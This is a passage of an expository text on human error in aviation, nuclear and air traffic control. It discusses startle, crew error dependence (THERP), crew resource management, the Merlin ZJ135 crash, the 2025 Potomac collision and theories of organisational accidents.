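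The part of the claim about task difficulty has better support. Kinney's review of earlier research found that stress impairs complex thinking more than simple perception and movement. The same amount of stress might therefore help an operator press a familiar shutdown button quickly but make it harder to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Attentional narrowing can also help or hinder, depending on whether the operator is concentrating on the right gauge. These distinctions are more useful to a designer than advice to keep operators moderately aroused, which nobody could follow without knowing each operator's best level.

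### Heart rate and pupil size

Diarra and colleagues consider heart rate and pupil size promising measures of startle and surprise. Both respond to arousal, but many things cause arousal. Kinney compared her pilots with people in other studies, and Diarra and colleagues give a range for people who hear a loud noise:

| Situation | Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|
| Industrial and traffic control with a low mental workload | About 2 |
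| Engine failure, expected | 4.5 |
| Stall, expected | 4.9 |
| Easier parts of a combat flight task | About 5 |
| Engine failure, unexpected | 9.0 |
| Loud noise | 7.5 to 15 |
| Very difficult combat manoeuvres | 10 to 15 |

A ten-beat rise in heart rate is not enough to tell whether a person is startled, frightened or working hard. Kinney inferred startle from the nine-beat rise because it resembled the response to a loud noise, but it is also close to the rise seen during difficult flying. Pupil size is no more specific, because pupils widen with mental effort as well as emotion. They also respond to light, so they can change when a pilot looks from a bright window to a dark panel.

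Heart rate and pupil size can also disagree. Before and during the unexpected stall, pupil size clearly increased in Kinney's pilots, but their heart rate rose less than 1.5 beats per minute above that of a normal flight. During the expected stall, heart rate rose more and pupil size did not change significantly. An alarm for high heart rate would also have done little to help a supervisor predict errors after the engine failure, because pilots who landed and pilots who crashed had similar readings. Researchers could identify a startle more reliably by recording the reflex itself, such as the eye-blink, along with the person's own report and actions.

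### Simulators and real danger

Chen and colleagues think startle in their simulator was probably weaker than in real emergencies, because the pilots knew they were safe. Kinney was more optimistic, because her pilots' hearts reacted about as strongly as those of people in other startle and high-stress studies. However, the combat pilots in her comparison were also in a simulator. A loud bang in a simulator can trigger the bodily response without making pilots fear for their lives.

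An older experiment suggests that belief in the danger matters. Hodges and Spielberger had volunteers track a moving target under threat of electric shock. Nobody received a shock, but heart rates rose more in the volunteers who most feared shocks. Pilots in a simulator have less to fear because they know they face nothing worse than criticism in the debriefing. They also expect things to go wrong, which reduces surprise.

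These differences suggest that simulator experiments understate the effects of startle and fear, but the experiments may still overstate how often crews fail on real flights. Chen and colleagues had airline pilots fly an unfamiliar type of aircraft alone, whereas on a real flight they would have had a colleague, a familiar cockpit and established procedures. Such experiments are better for showing which of two conditions is worse than for predicting how often crews will fail.

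The results transfer even less directly to nuclear control rooms. A reactor crew may have many minutes to act, so the first seconds of startle matter less than a wrong frame that lasts. At Three Mile Island, the crew explained away the hot pipe and the falling pressure for more than two hours, which looks much like a failure to reframe. Written procedures and several colleagues might have helped such a crew reconsider, or might have reinforced the first explanation. A useful test would give trained crews the same misleading fault with and without warning, record when each person changed their diagnosis, and vary the consequences of failure to see whether stress delayed the change.

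### USS Vincennes

The USS Vincennes disaster is the best-known case of people misreading correct data under threat. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes to decide what it was. An operator reported a military identification signal, others concluded it was an F-14 fighter, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member was calling out that it was descending and gaining speed. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian signal.

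Navy investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. They used the term "scenario fulfillment" for how the crew made the evidence fit an attack they already expected. This is close to what Landman and colleagues would later call a wrong frame. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before and killed 37 sailors, and the Vincennes was already under attack from the sea.

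Critics have offered explanations that depend less on stress. The ship's displays showed altitude only as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Another possible cause is a change of track number. The ships in the area shared radar data, and the number that the Vincennes first gave the airliner was later reassigned to a distant American aircraft. If someone asked about the old number, a correct answer could have described the wrong aircraft, in which case the crew may not have distorted anything.

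Others objected that focusing on the last few minutes excused earlier decisions. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides and judged the aircraft no threat, criticised the Vincennes for behaving aggressively before the airliner appeared. The Vincennes had entered Iranian waters while pursuing the gunboats, a fact the American government did not at first acknowledge. On this view, the captain's choices created much of the pressure under which his crew made mistakes.

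Nobody measured the crew's stress, and investigators inferred the distortion from the difference between the recordings and what people said. Moray identified a similar problem with complacency, where the error itself is much of the evidence for its supposed cause. The comparison with the Sides gives the stress explanation some support, since that ship was not in the gun battle, but its crew did not have exactly the same information. The recordings show that the crew believed something false about the aircraft, but not how much stress, expectation or the display contributed to the error.

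### Training for unexpected events

People can misinterpret events for different reasons, so researchers have tried different remedies. One is less predictable training. Airline pilots often rehearse a known sequence of failures, which teaches them the correct responses but gives them little practice at working out what has happened.

In a trial that Landman reports, twenty airline pilots practised handling uneven engine thrust and a stuck rudder in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft. Ten flew the exercises in a mixed order, with varied wind, timing and type of failure, and were at first told only that something would go wrong. The other ten repeated the same exercises in blocks and knew each time what would fail and how to respond. After 14 practice runs, both groups faced a new problem that called for the same principles, and more pilots in the group with unpredictable practice landed successfully.

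Because the two groups had the same number of runs, extra practice does not explain the result. But the trial introduced the variety, the mixed order and the lack of information together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The test also came soon after the practice, and no one checked whether the benefit lasted. Instructors who adopt the method will still have to make sure pilots learn each basic response properly, since neither group trained to full proficiency.

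Some airlines already teach another remedy, a short routine for the moments after an unexpected event. Landman tested one called COOL, which has four steps: calm down (breathe, sit up, relax the hands), observe (call out the basic instrument readings), outline the problem, and lead with a plan. The order reflects the model, because pilots deal with stress first and look at the whole situation before explaining it.

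Twelve airline pilots learned and practised the COOL routine, while another twelve learned about startle and surprise and flew the training scenarios without it. In four test scenarios, the COOL group made significantly better decisions but performed significantly worse in their immediate responses. Pilots sometimes began the routine when they should have been controlling the aircraft, although the instructors had told them to take urgent actions first and they had all understood this. They still gave it a median usefulness rating of four out of five, so pilots' approval is not a good enough reason to adopt such a routine.

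A third method did worse. An airline taught its pilots to turn their head slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague whenever they felt overwhelmed. Very few pilots used the method in the simulator scenario, and they had a low opinion of it, possibly because they had received less explanation and practice than the COOL group. The airline had no comparison group, so it could not tell whether the movement helped those who used it.

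A pause is riskier when time is short. In the earlier example, an operator had 40 seconds to deal with a failure, needed a median of 20, and ran out of time in about 8 per cent of cases. An eight-second pause leaves 32 seconds and raises the failure rate to about 17 per cent, unless it also speeds up the remaining work. To offset the lost time fully, it would have to cut the median from 20 seconds to 16. If the operator instead had four minutes and needed a median of two, the same pause would raise the failure rate only from about 8 to 9 per cent, and even a small improvement in diagnosis would make up for it. A pilot whose aircraft is rolling over should stop the roll before taking a deep breath, and training has to include enough such cases to make that order a habit.

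## When a crew catches errors and when it shares them

A pilot usually has a colleague in the next seat, and a reactor operator works alongside a whole shift. Airlines and plant owners count on the second person to notice what the first has missed. This gives less protection when both people tend to fail on the same occasions. Two people who look at different information and judge it separately will often catch each other's mistakes, but they may well fail together if they read the same misleading gauge or if one simply accepts what the other says.

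### The mathematics of dependence

Suppose each of two people misses 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time, so the second person cuts missed faults tenfold. But two operators may rely on the same broken sensor, have the same training and be tired from the same night shift, so they may miss the same faults. Risk analysts use "dependence" for the degree to which one person's error makes another's more likely.

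The most widely used equations for dependence come from the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. THERP has five levels of dependence. If N is the probability that the second person would miss a fault when working alone, the equations give the probability that they miss it after the first person has missed it.

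| Dependence | Chance that the second person also misses | When N is 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The three middle equations have the same form:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = d + (1 − d)N

where d is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. In effect, whatever defeated the first person is certain to defeat the second in a fraction d of cases, and in the rest the second person has their usual chance. When both people have the same miss rate, d is also the correlation between their errors.

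The second person's chance of repeating the first person's error never falls below d, the degree of dependence between them, however good the second person is. Suppose better training reduces each person's miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss falls a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01 per cent. At high dependence (d = 0.5), it falls only about elevenfold, from 5.5 to 0.5 per cent.

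The assumption that workers err independently matters most when they are already reliable. In one analysis of emergency ventilation for radioactive waste tanks, a maintenance worker had a 0.3 per cent chance of connecting the equipment wrongly, and a second worker had a 50 per cent chance of failing to correct the mistake. The chance of an uncorrected mistake was therefore 0.15 per cent. If the analysts had treated the workers as independent and multiplied 0.3 per cent by itself, their estimate would have been about 170 times lower.

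Swain and Guttmann chose these constants by judgement rather than from measurements of crews, and an analyst who applies them must also judge how closely two people are linked by time, place and task. Changing the rating of a check from low to high dependence nearly quadruples the estimated joint failure rate in the 10 per cent example, even though nothing in the plant has changed. The equations show how quickly the benefit of a second person can disappear, but they don't measure how much of it a particular crew has lost.

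A useful second opinion comes from someone who does not share the first person's belief but has enough information to test it. At Three Mile Island, the person who realised that the relief valve was open had just arrived and had no earlier diagnosis to defend. The captain of Air France 447 also entered the cockpit with no earlier diagnosis, but he had missed the climb and the first stall warnings, and he did not identify the stall.

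### One student or two

In her second experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person catches the errors that automation encourages. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, using the flight simulation and imperfect automated aid described earlier.

In each pair, one student acted as pilot, tracking the target and pressing all the buttons, and the other acted as co-pilot. Both had learned every task, and the experimenter told them they were both responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, in place of a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

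Pairs of students did not differ significantly from single students in how many unannounced events they missed or how many wrong directives they followed. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six directives. Training about these errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and there was no sign that pairs gained more from it than single students did.

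Skitka found no significant difference between single students and pairs, and her experiment was large enough to reject the idea that two students miss events independently. If they had done so, each as often as a student alone, and had reported everything they noticed, the overall average of 1.85 missed events would correspond to about 2.6 for single students and 1.1 for pairs. With 48 crews of each kind, she would almost certainly have detected a gap of that size, though she could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an event.

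The experiment is less informative about why the second student did not help. The co-pilots may have been looking at their arithmetic, which would have made them poor monitors for reasons unrelated to the pilot. Both students may have waited for the same aid to announce events, which would be dependence in the strict sense. Or a co-pilot may have noticed a problem and said nothing. Skitka scored only the crew's response, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

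Skitka also reviewed research on people who share a task. Harkins and Szymanski (1989) had people watch a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. It is one result of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others are responsible too. Diffusion can cancel the benefit of a second person even when the two people's errors are independent. In the earlier example, if each person's miss rate rises from 10 to about 32 per cent because they expect the other to be watching, two people together miss as many faults as one person making a full effort.

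Other studies in her review found that people usually perform better in front of others but sometimes perform worse, especially on unfamiliar or complex tasks. The psychologist Robert Zajonc explained both results by proposing that the presence of others strengthens a person's dominant response. If so, a pilot who habitually checks the gauges might check them more carefully with a colleague present, while one who habitually follows the computer might follow it more quickly.

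Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison. These experiments don't show that airliners need only one pilot, because neither measured the benefits of having a co-pilot to share the workload and take over from a colleague who is ill.

### Noticing, speaking and being heard

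To correct a colleague's error, a person has to notice it and say so, and the colleague has to respond:

P(correction) = P(notices) × P(speaks, having noticed) × P(colleague responds)

Suppose a co-pilot notices 90 per cent of the captain's errors, mentions 70 per cent of those, and gets a response 80 per cent of the time. The co-pilot then corrects only about half of the errors. If the captain makes a mistake on 10 per cent of occasions, an error goes uncorrected on about 5 per cent of occasions. That is close to the figure for high dependence, even though the co-pilot noticed most of the errors.

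A junior crew member's willingness to challenge a senior one depends partly on the authority gradient, the difference in perceived status between them. Harper, Kidera and Cullen tested its effect in 1971 by having airline captains feign a subtle incapacity during a simulated approach. In about a quarter of the runs, the aircraft hit the ground before the first officer took control. Some of those first officers may not have realised that anything was wrong, since a captain who sits upright and does nothing can look satisfied with the approach. Even so, a first officer who sees the aircraft descending towards the ground has reason to act without knowing whether the captain is ill.

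Junior crew members often speak up, but indirectly. The linguist Charlotte Linde found that in cockpit conversations, subordinates softened what they said to captains, and captains were less likely to take up softened suggestions. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither told him plainly that they had to land at once. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators faulted the captain for not responding to his colleagues' remarks, and the other two for either not recognizing how serious the fuel state was or not making him understand it.

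The pilots of the British Midland Boeing 737 that crashed near Kegworth, England, in January 1989 agreed on the wrong diagnosis, so a less steep authority gradient would not have helped them. A fan blade had broken in the left engine, but after a short exchange they decided that the right engine was at fault and throttled it back. The vibration and smoke happened to diminish, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis, and they shut the right engine down. The damaged left engine failed during the approach, and 47 people died.

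Passengers had seen flames coming from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right engine, some were puzzled, but none told the crew. They had independent information that the pilots lacked, but they also had good reason to assume that the pilots knew better.

A shared false belief and an unspoken doubt need different remedies. Encouraging a co-pilot to speak up does not help when the co-pilot is also wrong, and a separate instrument is of little use to a co-pilot who is afraid to mention what it indicates. Investigators can usually establish what the aircraft was doing from instruments and recordings, but a cockpit recorder cannot capture an unspoken doubt, so they are prone to mistake one problem for the other.

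### The NTSB's review of accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates airline accidents, tried to establish how common such failures were. Its study, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990. All involved airlines operating under Part 121, the federal rules for the larger US carriers. The NTSB did the study because it recognised that weaknesses elsewhere in the aviation system might have led to crews' errors.

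Investigators identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. In 31 of the accidents, or 84 per cent, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. Because of how the NTSB chose the accidents, this figure would be high even if crews were very good at checking each other, although people often quote it as evidence that crews are bad at it. Errors that a colleague catches in time rarely lead to a crash, so they rarely enter the sample. If first officers caught 99 per cent of captains' dangerous errors, the accidents would come from the remaining 1 per cent, and nearly all of them would include a failure to monitor or challenge.

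To find out how often monitoring works, researchers need to observe ordinary flights and count the errors that crews correct. Airlines now do this with trained observers in the cockpit, although pilots may be more careful than usual when they are being watched.

The review also found that the captain was flying, and the first officer monitoring, in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, which is harder to attribute to selection. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so each would be flying in about half of the accidents if it made no difference who flew. Assuming they flew equally often, accidents of this kind were at least four times as frequent when the captain was flying.

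An authority gradient would explain this well. A monitoring captain can order the first officer to break off an approach, while a monitoring first officer has to persuade a superior. But captains may choose to fly the most difficult approaches themselves, and bad weather would then account for part of the difference. A fair comparison would match flights for weather, airport and delay, but 37 accidents are too few for that.

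The NTSB also found that, among crews for which it had the information, 73 per cent of the accidents happened on the pilots' first day together and 44 per cent on their first flight. Pilots who have never worked together may be less willing to challenge each other, or slower to recognise that a colleague is behaving oddly. However, many airline crews are newly formed on any given day, so these percentages mean little without the share of safe flights that had equally new crews.

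### Crew resource management

Airlines responded to accidents such as Portland with training called crew resource management (CRM). It developed from a NASA workshop in 1979, and United Airlines introduced one of the first full programmes two years later. CRM teaches pilots to use everything available, including information from their colleagues, cabin crew and controllers. Captains practise asking for other opinions before they announce their own, and first officers practise raising a concern in increasingly direct terms until somebody acts on it. Crews also practise briefing each other and dividing up the work, so one person keeps flying the aircraft while another deals with a fault.

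According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1990), US airlines agreed by the end of the 1980s, despite their different operating cultures, that cockpit management and crew coordination urgently needed to improve. Its figures help explain the urgency. Between 1978 and 1987, flight crews were the primary cause of 82 of the 117 accidents with known causes that destroyed commercial jets worldwide, or 70 per cent. Another 27 accidents had no established cause, so the true share was between 57 and 76 per cent. Because the figures list only one primary cause for each accident, they do not separate poor coordination from other crew errors, or show how many accidents began with a fault that a better crew would have contained.

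Evaluations of CRM usually measure whether pilots liked the training and how it affected their attitudes, knowledge, behaviour and flight safety. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts in 2001. Pilots generally liked the training, and many studies found better attitudes and behaviour, but the effect on safety remained unclear. A second review in 2006 found more mixed results. In 2008, O'Connor and colleagues pooled the 16 evaluations that met stricter standards. They found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but too little evidence to establish an effect on accidents.

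Evidence about behaviour is the most useful, because a pilot can agree on a questionnaire that first officers should speak up and still keep quiet in the cockpit. Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker (1996) compared ways of teaching assertiveness and found that people became more assertive when they practised and received feedback, but that lectures and demonstrations alone were not enough to change their behaviour. However, most behavioural studies of crew resource management take place in simulators, where instructors judge crews who know their teamwork is being assessed.

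Accident rates are a poor test of crew resource management (CRM) training because accidents are so rare. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year, averages one serious accident per million flights, and halves that risk by introducing CRM. It would expect about ten accidents in the decade before the training and five in the decade after. A fall that large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so even a highly effective programme could look like luck. Pooling many airlines gives larger numbers, but airlines were also installing better ground-proximity and collision warnings during the same decades, and nobody randomly assigned some airlines to use CRM and others to go without it. The fall in accident rates since the 1970s is therefore consistent with either a large or a small benefit from CRM.

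Crew resource management (CRM) training probably does more to help crew members voice doubts than to prevent them from holding the same false belief. A first officer who has practised challenging captains is more likely to speak up when in doubt, but may have no doubts if both pilots share the same mistaken belief. Good briefings may even increase the dependence between the pilots' judgments if the crew adopts one pilot's explanation before anybody has checked it.

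### Merlin ZJ135

A British naval helicopter accident shows how a crew can agree on a diagnosis without testing it together. The helicopter, a Merlin, has three engines driving one main rotor. On the night of 4 September 2024, Merlin Mk4 ZJ135 was practising deck landings with the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, about 25 nautical miles off the south coast of England. The Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety in the British armed forces, published its inquiry in 2026. The fullest account of its findings comes from the news site UKNIP.

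A rubber diaphragm broke in the fuel system of the number two engine, which began to produce too much power. Automatic controls reduced the power of engines one and three to compensate. The controls worked as intended, according to LBC's *Royal Navy pilot, 31, died in helicopter crash*, but the crew had no indication of which engine was at fault. They saw warnings and low readings for the two healthy engines and concluded that both had failed. Bainbridge had described automation hiding a fault by compensating for it, and here the crew mistook the effects of the compensation for engine failures.

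The handling pilot, Lieutenant Rhodri Leyshon, said three times within 21 seconds that the helicopter was flying on one engine. Neither of the other crew members formally challenged this. The commander sent a Mayday reporting a double engine failure, and the crew began turning towards the carrier for a running landing, touching down while still moving forward. The inquiry concluded that this landing would "almost certainly" have succeeded.

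About 70 seconds into the emergency, the commander talked about shutting down engines one and three. Somebody then moved both engines' switches from FLIGHT directly to OFF. LBC's headline attributes the shutdown to the commander, but its article does not identify who moved the switches. Merlin procedures require a second crew member to confirm any movement of a flight-critical switch, but nobody confirmed this one. The helicopter then depended on only the faulty engine, which shut down automatically when it reached its overspeed limit. The crew could not restart the other two. Three minutes after the diaphragm broke, the helicopter hit the sea at about 62 knots. The commander and an aircrewman escaped, but Leyshon was badly injured and died.

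According to LBC's account of the inquiry's findings, each crew member worked in isolation on a different problem and did not take in information from the others. This isolation did not give them the benefit of independent judgement, which reduces errors only if several people judge the same question and then compare their answers. On this crew, one person decided which engines had failed, and the others built on his answer. Saying it three times added no evidence, though repetition can make a guess sound established. The Mayday call then repeated the answer to people outside the aircraft.

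Authority does not explain this very well. The handling pilot made the diagnosis, and the commander, who had the right to overrule him, accepted it. A steep authority gradient might explain the aircrewman's silence, but he may equally have shared the pilots' belief.

The missing confirmation was the last formal check before an action that the crew could not reverse, but it might not have prevented the shutdown. A confirmation is good at catching a slip, such as a hand on the switch for engine two when the crew meant engine one. Here the hand was on the switches the crew intended, so a colleague who already believed that engines one and three had failed would have seen the right numbers and agreed. If a THERP analyst assigned high dependence and a 10 per cent miss rate for an independent check, the confirmation would have stopped the shutdown 45 per cent of the time. At complete dependence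 it would never have done so.

The check would have been stronger if the second person had to diagnose the fault from the instruments before hearing what the first person thought. Rotor speed can, in principle, distinguish the two explanations, because losing two engines tends to slow the rotor, while one engine producing too much power tends to speed it up. Such a check takes time, but the crew had some, since they could have left both switches in FLIGHT and carried on to the carrier.

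The inquiry also judged it very likely that a collective loss of skill had weakened the crew's response. Both pilots had made too few recent deck landings and were at the exercise to get back up to date, and the commander was also out of date for deck landings with night-vision equipment. A shared lack of recent practice can make two pilots' errors dependent, because both may find the same problem hard.

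The engines were also less independent than they seemed. Investigators traced the broken diaphragm to a procedure that the engine's manufacturer, Safran, had introduced in 2020. The Leyshon family's solicitors write in Mondaq's *Defence Safety Authority Report Into Merlin Mk4 Crash Identifies Chain Of Failures* that the procedure was meant to deal with a separate manufacturing defect, but overstressed the part. Inspectors examined 117 other suspect diaphragms and found potentially dangerous damage in ten. Having three engines protects a helicopter against a random fault in one, but much less against a maintenance procedure that weakens the same part in all three.

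## How organisations shape what operators do

The Merlin crew's difficulties began partly outside the helicopter, with a maintenance procedure that weakened an engine part and with too few recent deck landings. Organisations decide how many people are on shift, how fast work arrives, which rules supervisors enforce and what happens to someone who reports a problem. By the time a fault occurs, those decisions have largely determined how much time, information and attention operators have to deal with it. The psychologist James Reason called the weaknesses these decisions create latent, because they can remain harmless for years until an error or a broken part exposes them.

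### The 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how choices about routes, schedules and staffing had left little besides visual lookout to prevent the collision.

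The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designs the routes and runs air traffic control, had put a helicopter route along the river close to the approach to runway 33. No procedure kept helicopters on the route apart from planes on the approach. Controllers relied mainly on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and becomes responsible for avoiding it. This kept traffic moving but depended on the pilot having spotted the right aircraft.

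Airlines made such encounters more likely by scheduling flights in clusters, and the regional control centre routinely sent arrivals closer together than the tower had requested. Tower controllers made gaps by asking some pilots to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway. They asked the jet's pilots to do this, and the new path crossed the helicopter route.

One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. The tower was below its staffing target, but the NTSB found that enough people were on duty that night to split the work. The supervisor could have ordered the split but saw no need. He had spent over four hours working control positions and had been supervising for over two, and the rules that guaranteed controllers regular breaks did not cover supervisors. The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined the two jobs, although having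 to write down a reason had made them more likely to consider the risk.

One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters. Some 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, he had ten aircraft and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought of asking for the two positions to be split, but then a helicopter left and he continued to work both. In the last two minutes before the collision he had up to 12 aircraft, and he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio messages. If the positions had been separate, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and another would have had five helicopters.

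About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception kept them from hearing that it was circling to runway 33. The instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he had probably picked out another aircraft among the lights to the south. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The helicopter was also about 100 feet higher than its altimeter indicated, an error within the permitted tolerances. The controller never told the jet's pilots about the helicopter, and they saw it one second before the collision.

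The NTSB put the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, along with the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings about it. It also listed the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation and the tower team's loss of situation awareness. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the conditions for the accident were in place long before that night.

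Some of those warnings were specific. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The route was not changed, and members of the group recalled no explanation. The group also proposed marking collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The agency removed that part of the route six weeks after the accident.

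Fear of blame explains some of the inaction. A former quality-control specialist at the tower told investigators that managers often discouraged reports of aircraft getting too close because they made the tower "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. However, controllers had filed about 40 voluntary safety reports a year and said they were comfortable doing so. Investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army, yet pilots in the brigade had filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the collision. Their battalion's safety officer spent about three quarters of his time on ground safety and occupational health. Protecting people who report hazards therefore achieves little unless they file reports and someone has the time and authority to respond.

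### Normalisation of deviance

The tower's operations manager testified that controllers routinely coped with tight spacing by "making it work". The NTSB concluded that years of relying on visual separation had caused practices to drift in a dangerous direction. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called a similar process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

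Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. The same sequence then recurred over several years:

1. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally acknowledge it as a risk.
3. They analyse it and find a margin of safety, for example because a ring could lose more rubber and still seal.
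4. Managers and engineers accept the risk.
5. The next shuttle returns safely, and the accepted damage becomes the standard for judging new damage.

A little erosion thus became acceptable, then more. By 1985 gas had got past the first ring in some joints and damaged the backup. Each step was small, but together they departed far from the original design. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer recommended waiting because freezing weather was forecast. NASA managers challenged them, and the manufacturer's managers overruled them.

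Vaughan argued that the shuttle engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules, including its procedures for accepting risks, although people often use her term "normalisation of deviance" to mean tolerated rule-breaking. Stricter enforcement can help when people skip a required step, but not when the official process has approved the departure. The Washington tower had both problems. The former specialist said that controllers often left out required radio phrases and had come to overuse visual separation, which was an authorised procedure.

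Perrow objected that Vaughan gave culture too much weight and power too little. He has some support from the night before the Challenger launch, when a senior manager told the manufacturer's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. But Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers themselves had kept approving flights until then.

The statistical error in the sequence is to treat a safe outcome as strong evidence of a small risk. If an operation has gone well n times, and the trials are independent and equally dangerous, the highest risk per trial still compatible with that record (at the usual 95 per cent level) is roughly

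p(max) ≈ 3/n

The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident, so its record could not rule out a risk of about 12 per cent per flight. It provided even less evidence about the risk of launching in freezing weather, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

Data that the FAA's safety programme gave investigators show the same problem in Washington. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. None of these encounters ended in a collision. By the formula, the risk could still have been as high as about one in 5,000 per encounter, or nearly one collision a year at 13 encounters a day. Thirty years without a collision would lower that limit only to about one every ten years. The near misses were more informative than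 the absence of accidents, since in 85 cases the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. But the FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody kept a consistent count.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Better management might have prevented both disasters. Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will inevitably combine into an accident sometimes, however good the management. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though he accepted that they might be rare. Safety devices can't remove the problem entirely, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact with others.

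Part of the argument concerns who should make decisions:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Central or local control | Central control (a dam) |
| **Complex interactions** | Local control (a university) | Both at once (a nuclear plant) |

In a tightly coupled system there is no time for debate, so Perrow thought operators should carry out responses that someone in authority has already worked out. In a complex system, nobody at the centre can foresee every combination of failures, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate and improvise. He believed an organisation could not train people both to obey immediately and to think for themselves, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

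The Washington collision does not fit this theory well, because controllers had foreseen both the place and the kind of accident. Perrow himself attributed most accidents to more ordinary failures, including poor management. The case is better evidence that organisations neglect warnings than that they cannot prevent accidents.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. Rank governs routine work on a carrier, but when aircraft are launching and landing in quick succession, whoever knows most about the immediate problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing if they see something wrong. Crews have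 also rehearsed a third arrangement for certain emergencies, in which everyone takes an assigned role.

On this evidence, central and local control can coexist because the organisation switches between them as conditions change. The psychologist Karl Weick added that long training gives people the same assumptions, so they tend to make compatible decisions without waiting for orders. In effect, the centre controls how people think about a problem but lets them choose what to do.

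The method depends on somebody noticing when to switch. The Washington supervisor had the authority to switch to an arrangement with two controllers, but his written guidance listed factors to consider without explaining how to weigh them. The controller under pressure was poorly placed to judge how close he was to his limit, and asking for help would have taken his attention from the traffic. A fixed trigger, such as a maximum number of aircraft per controller, would have removed the need for that judgement, though it would sometimes have split the work unnecessarily.

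It is also unclear whether the carriers refute Perrow. Their crews practise launching and landing many times a day, while a reactor crew may never encounter the combination of faults that matters. Carriers also have some slack, because a pilot who approaches badly can usually go round again. If slack explains much of the success, the observations support Perrow's view that loosening the coupling makes a system safer. A stronger test would be whether authority moves to the right person during a fast, unrehearsed emergency, but researchers can rarely arrange to observe one.

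### Sagan's objections

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected this to be a favourable case for high-reliability theory, because the military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. It had also never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but the archives contained many close calls.

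During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a sabotage alarm meant to protect weapons created a danger that its designers had not considered. A guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the wrong alarm ring, and pilots who believed that war had begun prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

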